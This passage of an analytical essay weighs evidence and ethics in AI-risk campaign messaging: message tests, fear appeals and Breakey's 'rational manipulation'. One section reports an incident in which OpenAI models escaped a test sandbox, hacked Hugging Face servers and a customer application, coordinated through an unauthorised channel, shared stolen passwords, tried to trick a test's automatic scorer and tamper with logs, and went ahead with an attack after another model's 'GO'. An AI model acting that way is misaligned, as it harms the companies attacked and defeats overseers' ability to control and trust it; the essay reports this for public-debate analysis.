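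In one experiment, American adults read seven or eight pages of neutral articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Some read a version that often described AI in human terms, while others read the same content without those descriptions. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether people could lose control of it. Among the 718 readers of these articles who passed a comprehension test, the wording made almost no difference to the answers. The data favoured no effect over a meaningful one on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was unclear.

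Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. This evidence is weaker, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which may explain some of the drop. But the question about society was the same both times, and the evidence of a change was strongest there. Although the articles were about catastrophe, they produced no clear change in whether readers thought that people might lose control of AI.

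Writing that a model "wants" something probably has little effect on readers in one sitting, but a campaigner can gain something by choosing what to write about. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of reading about machines that think might have a larger effect.

### Asking people which message would move them

The Seismic Foundation's message test is the most direct attempt to find out which AI risks a campaign should talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Over two days in October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least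 compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and extinction scored lowest. According to the abstract, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

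This technique, called best-worst scaling, produces a clear order because respondents have to choose between messages and can't call them all important, as they could if they rated each one separately. It also shows how strongly people preferred one message to another, but not how much effect any message would have. Suppose a jobs message would get six people in a hundred to sign a petition and an extinction message would get five. If respondents could tell which one moved them more, jobs would win most of the comparisons, perhaps by about the same margin as if the extinction message got no signatures. A campaigner who read the results might then drop a message that worked nearly as well.

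Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't measure what people believed before or after, so their test can't show that any of the 18 messages changed anyone's mind. The test relied on people to predict their own behaviour. The experiments with real petitions described earlier found almost no link between how far a conversation changed people's opinions and how many of them signed, which is a reason to doubt that people's sense of what is compelling is a good guide to what they will do.

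The Seismic researchers' own focus groups raise a similar doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be very compelling and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, neither liked nor disliked. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

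### Warnings and a real incident

The test also took place before people had a striking real example to think about. Nine months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers call it the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about.

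That summer the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round in August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

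The contrast makes sense because a listener can dismiss a chief executive's warning as a boast about how powerful his product is, but it is harder to see why OpenAI would invent an embarrassing security failure. Still, the change of script wasn't a clean experiment. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which participants received much better. There was no control group, and Engagious gives no figures for the "sizable" effect it reports. People in focus groups also hear one another's reactions, so horror can spread from one participant to the rest.

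Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. We can infer little from this about how the safety message would do against a real industry campaign, which would presumably have better arguments.

Engagious summarises the incident as an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". A sandbox is a virtual computer in which a developer lets a model work without access to the outside world.

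The escape and the hacking both happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it by exploiting flaws in a service meant to let them install software. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI cloud company.

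"Deception" is less accurate. OpenAI describes the behaviour as cheating, in which the models went looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry that gives more support to "deception". For days the models worked together on ways to trick the test's automatic scorer into accepting their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. That is deception of a sort, but a voter who hears the word will probably imagine an AI system lying to a person.

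The summary also leaves out the setting. OpenAI's first statement, in July (OpenAI, 2026), already explained that the test instructs models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and that the company had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. Its longer account in August added that the protections it uses for customers weren't running. When the company later recreated the situation with its ordinary ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some models in the original incident had also refused to join in, and one noted that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical".

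Someone who learned all this might well be less frightened, but the full account also contains alarming details. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Models stuck on these tasks left messages for one another through a channel that nobody had given them, shared stolen passwords and divided up the work. One model recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company, paused, and went ahead after another model posted "GO". An OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't grasp what it meant. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says no human directed the dangerous actions.

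A campaigner can therefore tell a good story and still be accurate. The software developer Simon Willison covered the incident the day after OpenAI's first statement, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). He calls the story wild, and within two sentences tells readers that this was a security test, that the guardrails were off, and that the model was trying to steal the answers. A campaign could add the same context in a dozen words.

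The incident is also real evidence, unlike the campaigner's invented story about a family's last day, but one incident shouldn't change a careful listener's estimate very much. Suppose the voter thinks an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for a catastrophe, and a 45% chance if it isn't. Because the incident is twice as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe, his estimate of that risk should rise from 2% to about 4%, still well below the campaigner's 10%.

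### Whether talk of extinction distracts or persuades

Other critics object to extinction as a theme because they think it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk weren't constructive and called for discussion of actual risks instead.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

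In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms.

The article's title is a bit firmer than its results. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A safer conclusion is that Hoes and Gilardi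 looked for a distraction effect on readers and didn't reliably find one.

Their experiments also don't test a more plausible version of the complaint. A reader can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. A committee could spend the spring on superintelligence and never get to biased hiring software, even if everyone remained as concerned about hiring software as before.

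Extinction came last in the Seismic test, but a few headlines about it changed what people thought AI could do. Both findings can be right, because a message can be less compelling than others and still have an effect. The second finding may be more useful to campaigners.

One example of persuasion about extinction is more dramatic but much weaker as evidence. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly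 bad rose from 50% to 70%.

The size of that change is partly an effect of the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose by only about six points, and most people gave the same answer as before. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them and six lowered them. Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers, and two lowered them.

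This audience was also unlike the general public. People who attend an evening talk about AI killing everyone tend to be worried already, and these attendees were more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5%. The Harvard question asked people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, which probably raised their estimates. Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys, there was no control group, and one of the two authors was the speaker.

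Soares faced objections on stage for over half an hour, and newcomers still moved towards his view. This gives some reason to doubt that a campaigner has to hide the other side's arguments to persuade anyone, though the newcomers might have moved further without the objections.

### Winning one argument with another

The main practical conclusion of Trippenbach and colleagues is that campaigners who want protection against catastrophe should start by talking about jobs and children, and keep doing so until AI becomes an issue that politicians can't ignore. Governments would then adopt rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government might create these rules because chatbots had harmed teenagers, but once it had inspectors and a testing regime, it could use them against larger dangers.

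Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy supplies grew into one lasting political cause. They acknowledge that this may not happen again. Politicians could satisfy the public with parental controls or age limits on chatbots and then move on. The industry might also fight back by calling the concerns a moral panic.

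The plan is most convincing for rules that would help against both kinds of danger. A requirement to test models before release could catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that helps people make weapons, though the tests would differ. Engagious' results suggest that such rules can win support without much emphasis on extinction. In its first round, participants supported all six policies it proposed, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

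The treaty is a much harder case. It would halt work on the most capable AI worldwide but leave the existing chatbots that harm children running. A parent who backs it to protect her daughter has misunderstood what it does. Jobs are a better argument, because a halt would probably slow automation. But a voter who backs the treaty only to protect his job has no reason to oppose a deal that drops it and pays for retraining instead. Campaigners who win support by appealing to a concern that isn't their own may lose it when someone offers an easier way to address that concern.

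Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They apply it to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot. They think it makes people believe such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend using vivid stories of present harm to raise the issue's profile, "regardless of how common they may be".

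If a campaigner chooses a story partly because they expect it to make people overestimate how often something happens, the campaigner is relying on that mistaken belief, which is uncomfortably close to what the trickery account describes.

A partial defence is that the stated aim is to make people care about AI policy, and the exaggerated estimate could be a side effect. A single case can also justify a rule without any statistics. If a company's product encouraged one child to harm himself and a cheap change would have prevented it, a legislator doesn't need to know whether there were five such cases or five hundred. But the number matters a lot if she is choosing between a cheap change and an expensive one, or between this problem and another.

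The campaigner can correct most of this exaggeration by saying what is known about how many cases there are, even if that is only "nobody has a reliable count, and it may be rare". If she leaves this out because the story works better when people think the problem is common, the exaggeration is deliberate.

### Breakey's five conditions

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for misleading people with true statements in a good cause. The speaker gives real reasons for something she believes, so the persuasion is rational, but she manipulates listeners by secretly controlling which reasons they get to consider.

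Suppose the campaigner from the treaty case teaches a free evening class about AI at a public library, and the voter signs up. She tells the class about the Hugging Face incident and argues that it shows why the world needs the treaty. She doesn't mention that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a hacking test. She considers this a distraction, because somebody will always run a powerful model without safeguards. She also expects that the voter would seize on it and stop listening. Breakey's definition has five conditions, all of which must hold.

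1. *Persuasive aim.* The speaker is trying to get the listener to accept a particular conclusion. The campaigner wants the voter to support the treaty. If she had only wanted to keep a good discussion from wandering off, and didn't mind what he concluded, this condition would fail.
2. *Sincere thesis.* The speaker thinks her conclusion is true and rationally justified. The campaigner does. The lobbyist who privately thinks that AI risk is nonsense doesn't, so what she does is plainer dishonesty.
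3. *Misleading evidence.* The speaker knows a true fact that she suspects the listener would treat as important evidence against her conclusion, wrongly in her opinion. Here it is the reduced safeguards. If the campaigner had never read OpenAI's account, she would be badly prepared but not manipulative. Breakey doesn't expect people to search their memories for every possible objection.
4. *Deliberate suppression.* The speaker leaves the fact out because she is afraid it will lead the listener to the wrong conclusion. That is exactly the campaigner's reason. Putting the fact in tiny print at the bottom of a handout, in the hope that nobody reads it, would count as well.
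5. *Innocent expectations.* The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The voter came to a class at a library and assumes that a teacher will tell him the main facts. At a rally for the treaty he would have known better.

So the campaigner is guilty here, but not in the base version of the treaty case, because there she tells the voter about the facts that count against her. Breakey makes clear that a speaker who escapes the definition may still be doing something wrong. The definition describes one kind of bad argument and isn't a general test of honesty.

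Breakey mainly objects that the voter never agreed to this. He wanted to decide based on everything he would have thought relevant, and the campaigner took part of that decision away from him without his knowledge. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it stops working if she tells the class what she is doing.

She may also be wrong to think the fact is a red herring. If ordinary protections make this behaviour a hundred times rarer, the voter could reasonably ask whether a law requiring them during tests would achieve much of what the treaty would, at a fraction of the cost. Perhaps she has a good answer, but by hiding the fact she has kept him from asking. The fact is also on OpenAI's website. If he finds it there a week later, he may decide that the incident means nothing and that she can't be trusted. He would then be further from her view than if she had told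 him the fact and explained why it didn't change her mind.

Breakey allows that rational manipulation might be right in rare cases where the stakes are very high and time is short. Campaigners who fear extinction will naturally think their case qualifies. But he also says that anyone who interferes with another person's beliefs for the sake of the truth has to be extremely confident that they know the truth, and that people tend to overrate their own judgement. A campaigner who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can be confident that the risk deserves attention, but it is much harder to be confident that the treaty is the best response and that every contrary fact is misleading.

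The jobs-and-children strategy can meet the same conditions. Suppose the campaigner talks to the voter only about jobs and children and asks him to support the treaty. She knows the treaty is designed to prevent a catastrophe and would do nothing about existing chatbots. He would obviously want to know this. If she keeps it from him because he might lose interest, the first four conditions hold, and the fifth depends on who he thinks he is talking to.

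### How far the defences go

Campaigners can rightly reply that every message has a frame, so no one can demand a perfectly neutral one. Someone describing the Hugging Face incident stresses something whether she begins with the escape or with the test conditions. Breakey agrees that putting one's best evidence first isn't rational manipulation. But having to choose a frame doesn't excuse every choice. Several are usually available, and some give people a more accurate picture than others. A campaigner can also use more than one, for example by giving the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it in the same sentence.

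Lack of time is a good excuse for leaving an awkward fact out of a 30-second advertisement, but a poor one for leaving it out of an hour's class or a campaign that has emailed the same person for two years. Breakey makes this point about long and repeated communications, which eventually have room for the fact, so leaving it out becomes a decision. The length of the fact also matters. A full account of why experts disagree about extinction won't fit into an advertisement, but "during a test with safeguards reduced" will. A writer addressing thousands of people can't answer every reader's private objection, but she should answer those she knows most of them would have.

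Campaigners can also say that everybody expects advocates to be partial. This is probably their best defence when an organisation declares its cause openly, but people expect partiality only about the cause they know of. If a group called Parents for Safer Chatbots existed mainly to win a treaty against superintelligence, its supporters would expect one-sided material about chatbots, but they would have no reason to expect that the group chose that subject because extinction did badly in a message test. Breakey thinks manipulation is still possible where expectations are unclear, as with newspaper columnists who have known political views but sometimes argue against their own side. Much AI campaigning comes from people in roughly that position, such as scientists and video creators.

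The last defence is that harms to workers and children are real, and many people care about them more than about extinction. If a campaigner wants safety testing or liability rules that would reduce those harms, this defence succeeds completely, even if she fears something else more. It is weak when the policy she wants would hardly affect the harms she describes, as with the treaty and the harms from existing chatbots.

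The defence is somewhat odd even when it works, because the campaigner believes that the voter and his family may die in an AI catastrophe. If she talks to him for an hour about jobs and never mentions this, she has withheld the fact she considers most important to his future. A doctor who persuaded a patient to stop smoking by talking only about the price of cigarettes would be giving him a good reason, but he would still have a right to ask why she hadn't mentioned the damage to his lungs.

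The script that Engagious found most successful avoids this problem. It starts with present complaints such as jobs and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face incident, an open statement that AI might one day threaten humanity by itself, and only then a request for new rules. Listeners hear the frightening claim before they decide whether to support the rules, and can reject it. A campaigner who used this order to argue for the treaty would still have to say which of the listed harms the treaty would prevent.

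## Fear and hope in warnings about AI

Once campaigners have chosen which facts to stress, they have to decide how frightening to make them. A fear appeal describes a threat to arouse fear, then suggests a response. Health campaigns have used fear appeals against smoking, alcohol and infectious disease for decades, and psychologists have tested them in hundreds of experiments. Very few of those experiments concerned AI, so how well their findings apply to AI warnings depends on how closely those warnings resemble ones about health threats such as tetanus.

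### How fear leads to action or avoidance

Researchers often start from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Innocenti (2011), in *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals*, describes it as a sequence of judgements by the listener. People first judge how bad the threat would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (their susceptibility). If the threat seems small, they lose interest and don't go on to consider a response.

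If the threat seems large, people then judge response efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy, which is whether they could carry it out. Those who think the efficacy outweighs the threat will try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. Those who feel threatened but see no effective response will try to control their fear instead, and may reject the message altogether, perhaps telling themselves that it is manipulative.

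According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that anxious listeners might avoid a message by no longer paying attention, turning on the person who had made them anxious, or forgetting the message and playing down the danger.

*Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals* (Dupuis and Renaud, 2020) uses computer backups to illustrate a complete fear appeal. The message warns people that they could lose all their photos, says that regular backups would prevent this, explains how to set up automatic backups, and adds that 98% of users find the service extremely easy.

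Completing a warning about AI in this way is much harder. Suppose a video tells the voter from the treaty case that AI could kill his family, and asks him to sign a petition for the treaty. The severity could hardly be greater, and self-efficacy is high too, because signing takes a minute. But he may doubt that his signature would affect the government, that the government could get other countries to agree, or that those countries would keep their word. If the model is right, the more the video frightens him, the more these doubts matter.

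### What experiments on other dangers have found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If opinions about a treaty had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, this effect would move them by about 7 points.

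The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy, when it described the danger as both severe and likely to affect the audience, and when it recommended a single action, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting change of habit. It was also larger in audiences with more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. However, they measured how much fear a message depicted, and only 71 of the 248 studies checked how afraid people felt.

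Their results favour fear appeals more than some others do. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that fear appeals could provoke defensive avoidance as well as protective action, and that strong ones changed behaviour most when the message also made a good case for the recommended response. *Appeals fear*, a reference entry, concludes that fear appeals work only when people believe the response is effective and that they can carry it out.

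One likely reason for the disagreement is that Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message mentioned efficacy, not what its audience believed about it. Smokers don't need an advertisement to tell them that quitting would help. Few people have any view on whether an AI treaty would work, so leaving this out matters more in an AI campaign.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to examine response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) separately from self-efficacy (whether people can do it). Fear appeals had more effect on intentions and behaviour when they included information that the action works, but assuring people that they could do it made no difference. This is useful to AI campaigners because almost anyone can sign a petition, and the main doubt is whether signing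 achieves anything.

Researchers often measure what people say they will do, which is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people shown a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get the vaccine than people shown one without it.

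In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a climate experiment that tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. But no approach got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. A campaigner who judges a frightening video about AI by how often people share it may therefore overestimate how much it gets them to act.

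Threatening messages might also annoy people into resisting, which psychologists call reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance meta analyses* (2025) gives little support to this worry. Across 12 comparisons, messages about what people stood to lose provoked no more reactance than messages about what they stood to gain. But messages about losses can be much milder than warnings that everyone could die, so the finding may not apply to those warnings.

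Warnings about AI also differ from most health warnings in who benefits from the response. A woman who gets a tetanus vaccine protects herself, but signing a petition for a treaty barely changes her own chance of survival, however good the treaty is. Climate change is a closer comparison in this respect, so campaigners should probably give more weight to the discouraging tree-planting result than to the encouraging average for health messages.

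### Fear and hope in articles about AI

The most relevant experiment on AI comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, which its author, Johanna, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article discussed only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from the risks to those efforts. The control group read none of these.

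The fear article raised readers' estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fear article's readers rated the risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it a 1. The effect might have been larger if readers hadn't found the fear article less credible.

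It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Fear was associated with more support for the pause, and hope with less.

The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but the differences between the articles weren't significant. Support was highest on average among people who read the hope article, but the data don't establish the claim, in an automatic summary on the same page, that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. They also don't show that hope made the hope article work, because people who felt afraid were also more likely to support regulation. Johanna thinks the hope article did well at least partly because readers found it credible and came away thinking that regulation would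 be effective. This fits Witte's model, in which people need to believe in the response as well as the threat.

Both the fear article and the hope article made people slightly more inclined to read about AI risk and bring it up in conversation.

These results are too weak to justify a campaign on their own. Johanna says this was her first study of the kind, she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and she had trouble choosing the right statistics. As a commenter pointed out, she also used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles might explain the differences. Only the hope article described efforts to reduce the risk, so the articles differed in facts as well as emotion. Although she assigned the articles at random, people who already favoured a pause may have been more likely to feel afraid.

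If the results hold up, a campaigner who wants a pause has a motive to leave out promising safety work. That work gives readers some reason to think a pause is less urgent, and they would probably want to know about it. Leaving it out to keep them afraid looks a lot like Breakey's rational manipulation.

### Whether talk of extinction triggers denial of death

Extinction came last among the messages the Seismic Foundation tested. This may be because people can't bear to think about death and so dismiss any message that brings it up. The idea resembles terror management theory, the theory that reminders of death make people anxious and that they protect themselves by boosting their self-esteem.

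The theory predicts that a warning that mentions death should do especially well if it recommends something that improves people's self-esteem, such as a diet, and especially badly if it asks them to give such a thing up. Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed 248 studies, 89 of which involved mentions of death. They tested these two predictions, and a third about delayed effects, and found no support for any of them.

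Warnings about AI could still lead to denial. Cancer threatens only the reader's own life, whereas extinction would also take away the children, work and country through which many people hope to leave something behind, so warnings about it might provoke a stronger reaction.

However, the limited evidence on AI warnings suggests that denial is not the usual response. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, and Johanna's most frightening article raised estimates of existential risk more than the other articles did. If readers usually responded with denial, we would expect such messages to lower these ratings or leave them unchanged.

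A simpler explanation of the low ranking is that many people find extinction by AI far-fetched, or remote compared with losing their jobs. The denial theory is also rather too convenient for campaigners, because it lets them treat disagreement as avoidance. If the voter hears the campaigner's whole case and stays at 2%, he may be avoiding a painful thought, or he may have noticed a weak argument. She should ask him for his reasons before deciding which.

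### When people ought to be afraid

Even if fear makes people act, it doesn't follow that they ought to feel it. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, distinguishes several meanings of "you ought to be afraid". It can mean that fear is fitting, or matches the danger in kind and strength. A child's fear of monsters under the bed isn't fitting, because there are no monsters. It can also mean that fear is expedient, or helpful. A scuba diver in trouble may have every reason to be afraid, but panic will make it harder for her to reach the surface safely. Or it can mean that a good person would be afraid.

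Campaigners can easily confuse fear that fits the danger with fear that helps their cause. Johanna's experiment suggests that fear helps people who want a pause, but it can't show whether the danger warrants that much fear. On the trickery account, arousing fear that doesn't fit the danger is manipulative even if it leads to a good policy.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people had a duty to become afraid. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology lets us harm people who will live long after us, while our feelings still respond mainly to what is near. He believed moral knowledge can't move the will without feeling, so we must summon the missing fear by imagining what could happen. He worried less about nuclear war than about the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet. He considered fear only a "first word" and expected people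 to go on to think.

One objection is that nobody can feel afraid on command. Ferguson replies by drawing on Aristotle, who connected fear with imagination. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately remember it as he approaches the junction again, and so drive more carefully. Ferguson therefore interprets Jonas's duty as a duty to imagine, which we can at least partly control.

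On this reading, Jonas gives some support to the campaigner who tells a story about a family's last day, but the story is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

Ferguson raises several objections to Jonas's wider project. Argument alone may be enough to make people take future generations seriously. Jonas didn't specify who should be afraid or how much, so it is unclear whether children should fear the end of the world. Fear can turn into despair, fatigue or stubborn denial. Jonas was also willing to accept a temporary loss of freedom for the sake of survival, and critics accused him of authoritarianism. AI campaigners should take this last objection seriously, because frightened people may agree to emergency powers they would refuse when calm.

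Fear can also leave people unsure how to go on with their lives, an experience the philosopher Ami Harbin calls disorientation. In *Disorientation and Moral Life* (2016), she argues that such experiences can improve people morally even when they don't help them reach a decision. Someone who takes extinction seriously for the first time may wonder whether to have children or save for a pension, and on a view like Harbin's, this may not be purely harmful. But a disoriented person may be less able to judge a treaty, and a campaigner who disorients thousands of strangers can't know which of them will be better for it.

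### How much fear is too much

If fear should match the danger, a campaigner needs a way to tell when she has gone too far, and her own estimate of the risk is a good place to start. Suppose her film moves the voter in the treaty case from 2% to 30%, when she herself puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. By her standard, his estimate was too low and is now too high, at three times her own. A film that moved him to 8% would bring him closer to her estimate without exceeding it.

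The two films would need very different evidence to justify their effects. By Bayes' rule, moving from 2% to 8% takes evidence about 4 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 2% to 30% takes evidence 21 times as likely. If the campaigner had evidence that strong and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, she must have started at about half a percent.

The voter may not need the extra fear anyway. In the earlier example, the treaty was worth supporting if the risk was above 5%, so a voter who puts the risk at 8% already has reason to support it.

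Staying below her own estimate doesn't by itself make the film acceptable, because her estimate may be wrong. The voter might also have reached 8% for a bad reason, such as ominous music.

Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose 100 voters put the risk at 2% before the film, and afterward 90 still say 2% but ten say 62%. The average is now 8%, but the film has had no effect on most of the audience and has terrified the rest. Campaigners who test a film should therefore check how many people end up at the extremes. They should also ask how people feel, because two people who both put the risk at 8% may differ greatly in how afraid they are.

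Appeals to hope can also shift beliefs too far. If an industry video about safety research lowers the legislator's estimate of the risk from 2% to 0.1%, but its makers privately believe the risk is 3%, they have misled her.

A campaigner talking with a voter can ask how great he now thinks the risk is, and correct him if his estimate is higher than hers. She can't do that with everyone who watches a film, but she can test the film on a small audience first and state her own estimate in it.

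### Fear appeals as arguments

Innocenti thinks models like Witte's leave out the speaker. She studied Virginia's debates over ratifying the United States Constitution, in which delegates on both sides predicted disaster. Patrick Henry, who opposed ratification, warned that the president would become a king with the army behind him. Other delegates accused Henry of frightening people instead of reasoning with them.

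According to Innocenti, a person who predicts disaster in public takes a risk, because others can blame her for poor judgement or fearmongering. Listeners can infer that she probably looked into the matter before taking this risk, which gives them some reason to heed her beyond the evidence she presents. Listeners also take on a risk, because once they have heard the grounds for fear, they can't easily claim that they saw no danger, and they have to act or explain why they disagree. Intense language increases the pressure on both sides by making the speaker more open to charges of manipulation and prompting listeners to demand better reasons. Innocenti concludes that even an apparently manipulative appeal may improve a debate.

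She also uses the debates to question Witte's explanation of why people call messages manipulative. The vote was so close that any delegate could think his vote might decide it, so the delegates who complained had little reason to feel helpless. They more likely thought the evidence was weak or the language excessive.

Her argument works best in a setting like Virginia's, where delegates debated for three weeks, knew who was speaking and could answer back. A cinema audience can't answer back, and an influencer with a secret sponsor risks much less than Henry did. It is also hard to hold anyone to account for a prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to credit a correct one, and a campaigner whose prediction hasn't come true can say that the danger is still ahead or that the warning worked.

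Michael Pfau, whose account Innocenti discusses, sets a stricter standard. He thinks a responsible fear appeal draws attention to a danger the audience has overlooked, presents it as avoidable, and opens a debate about what to do. Innocenti objects that this excludes the ordinary purpose of a fear appeal, to get people to do what the speaker recommends. That purpose seems legitimate, but Pfau's standard is a useful check on the treaty campaigner. If she frightens the voter and then treats every alternative to the treaty as foolish, she is using his fear to shut down the debate.

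Dupuis and Renaud offer more practical rules. They interviewed six researchers who had studied fear appeals in computer security, and surveyed 11 heads of security and 400 members of the public. Among the public, 44% approved of using fear in security messages and 47.5% didn't. When people chose words for how such messages made them feel, 43% picked "uneasy" and fewer than 6% picked "empowering". One researcher had exaggerated a danger in a study, which caused so much anger that he said he wouldn't do it again. A head of security described a scheme that largely stopped bad behaviour but left staff distrusting his department long afterwards.

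From these answers, Dupuis and Renaud derived six principles:

1. Get approval from a research ethics board.
2. Make the benefits clear to the people who receive the message.
3. Don't deceive them without a strong justification.
4. Recommend something that they can feasibly do.
5. Calibrate the message by monitoring how much fear it causes and what side effects it has, and be ready to stop.
6. Debrief people afterwards.

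The principles are mainly for researchers, and campaigners don't normally have ethics boards or hold debriefings. A campaign could still ask a critic to review a film before its release and give frightened viewers somewhere to take their questions. The rule on deception shouldn't apply to campaigns unchanged, because a campaigner who deceives voters wants them to act on what they believe, and usually can't tell them the truth an hour later as a researcher can with volunteers.

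### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

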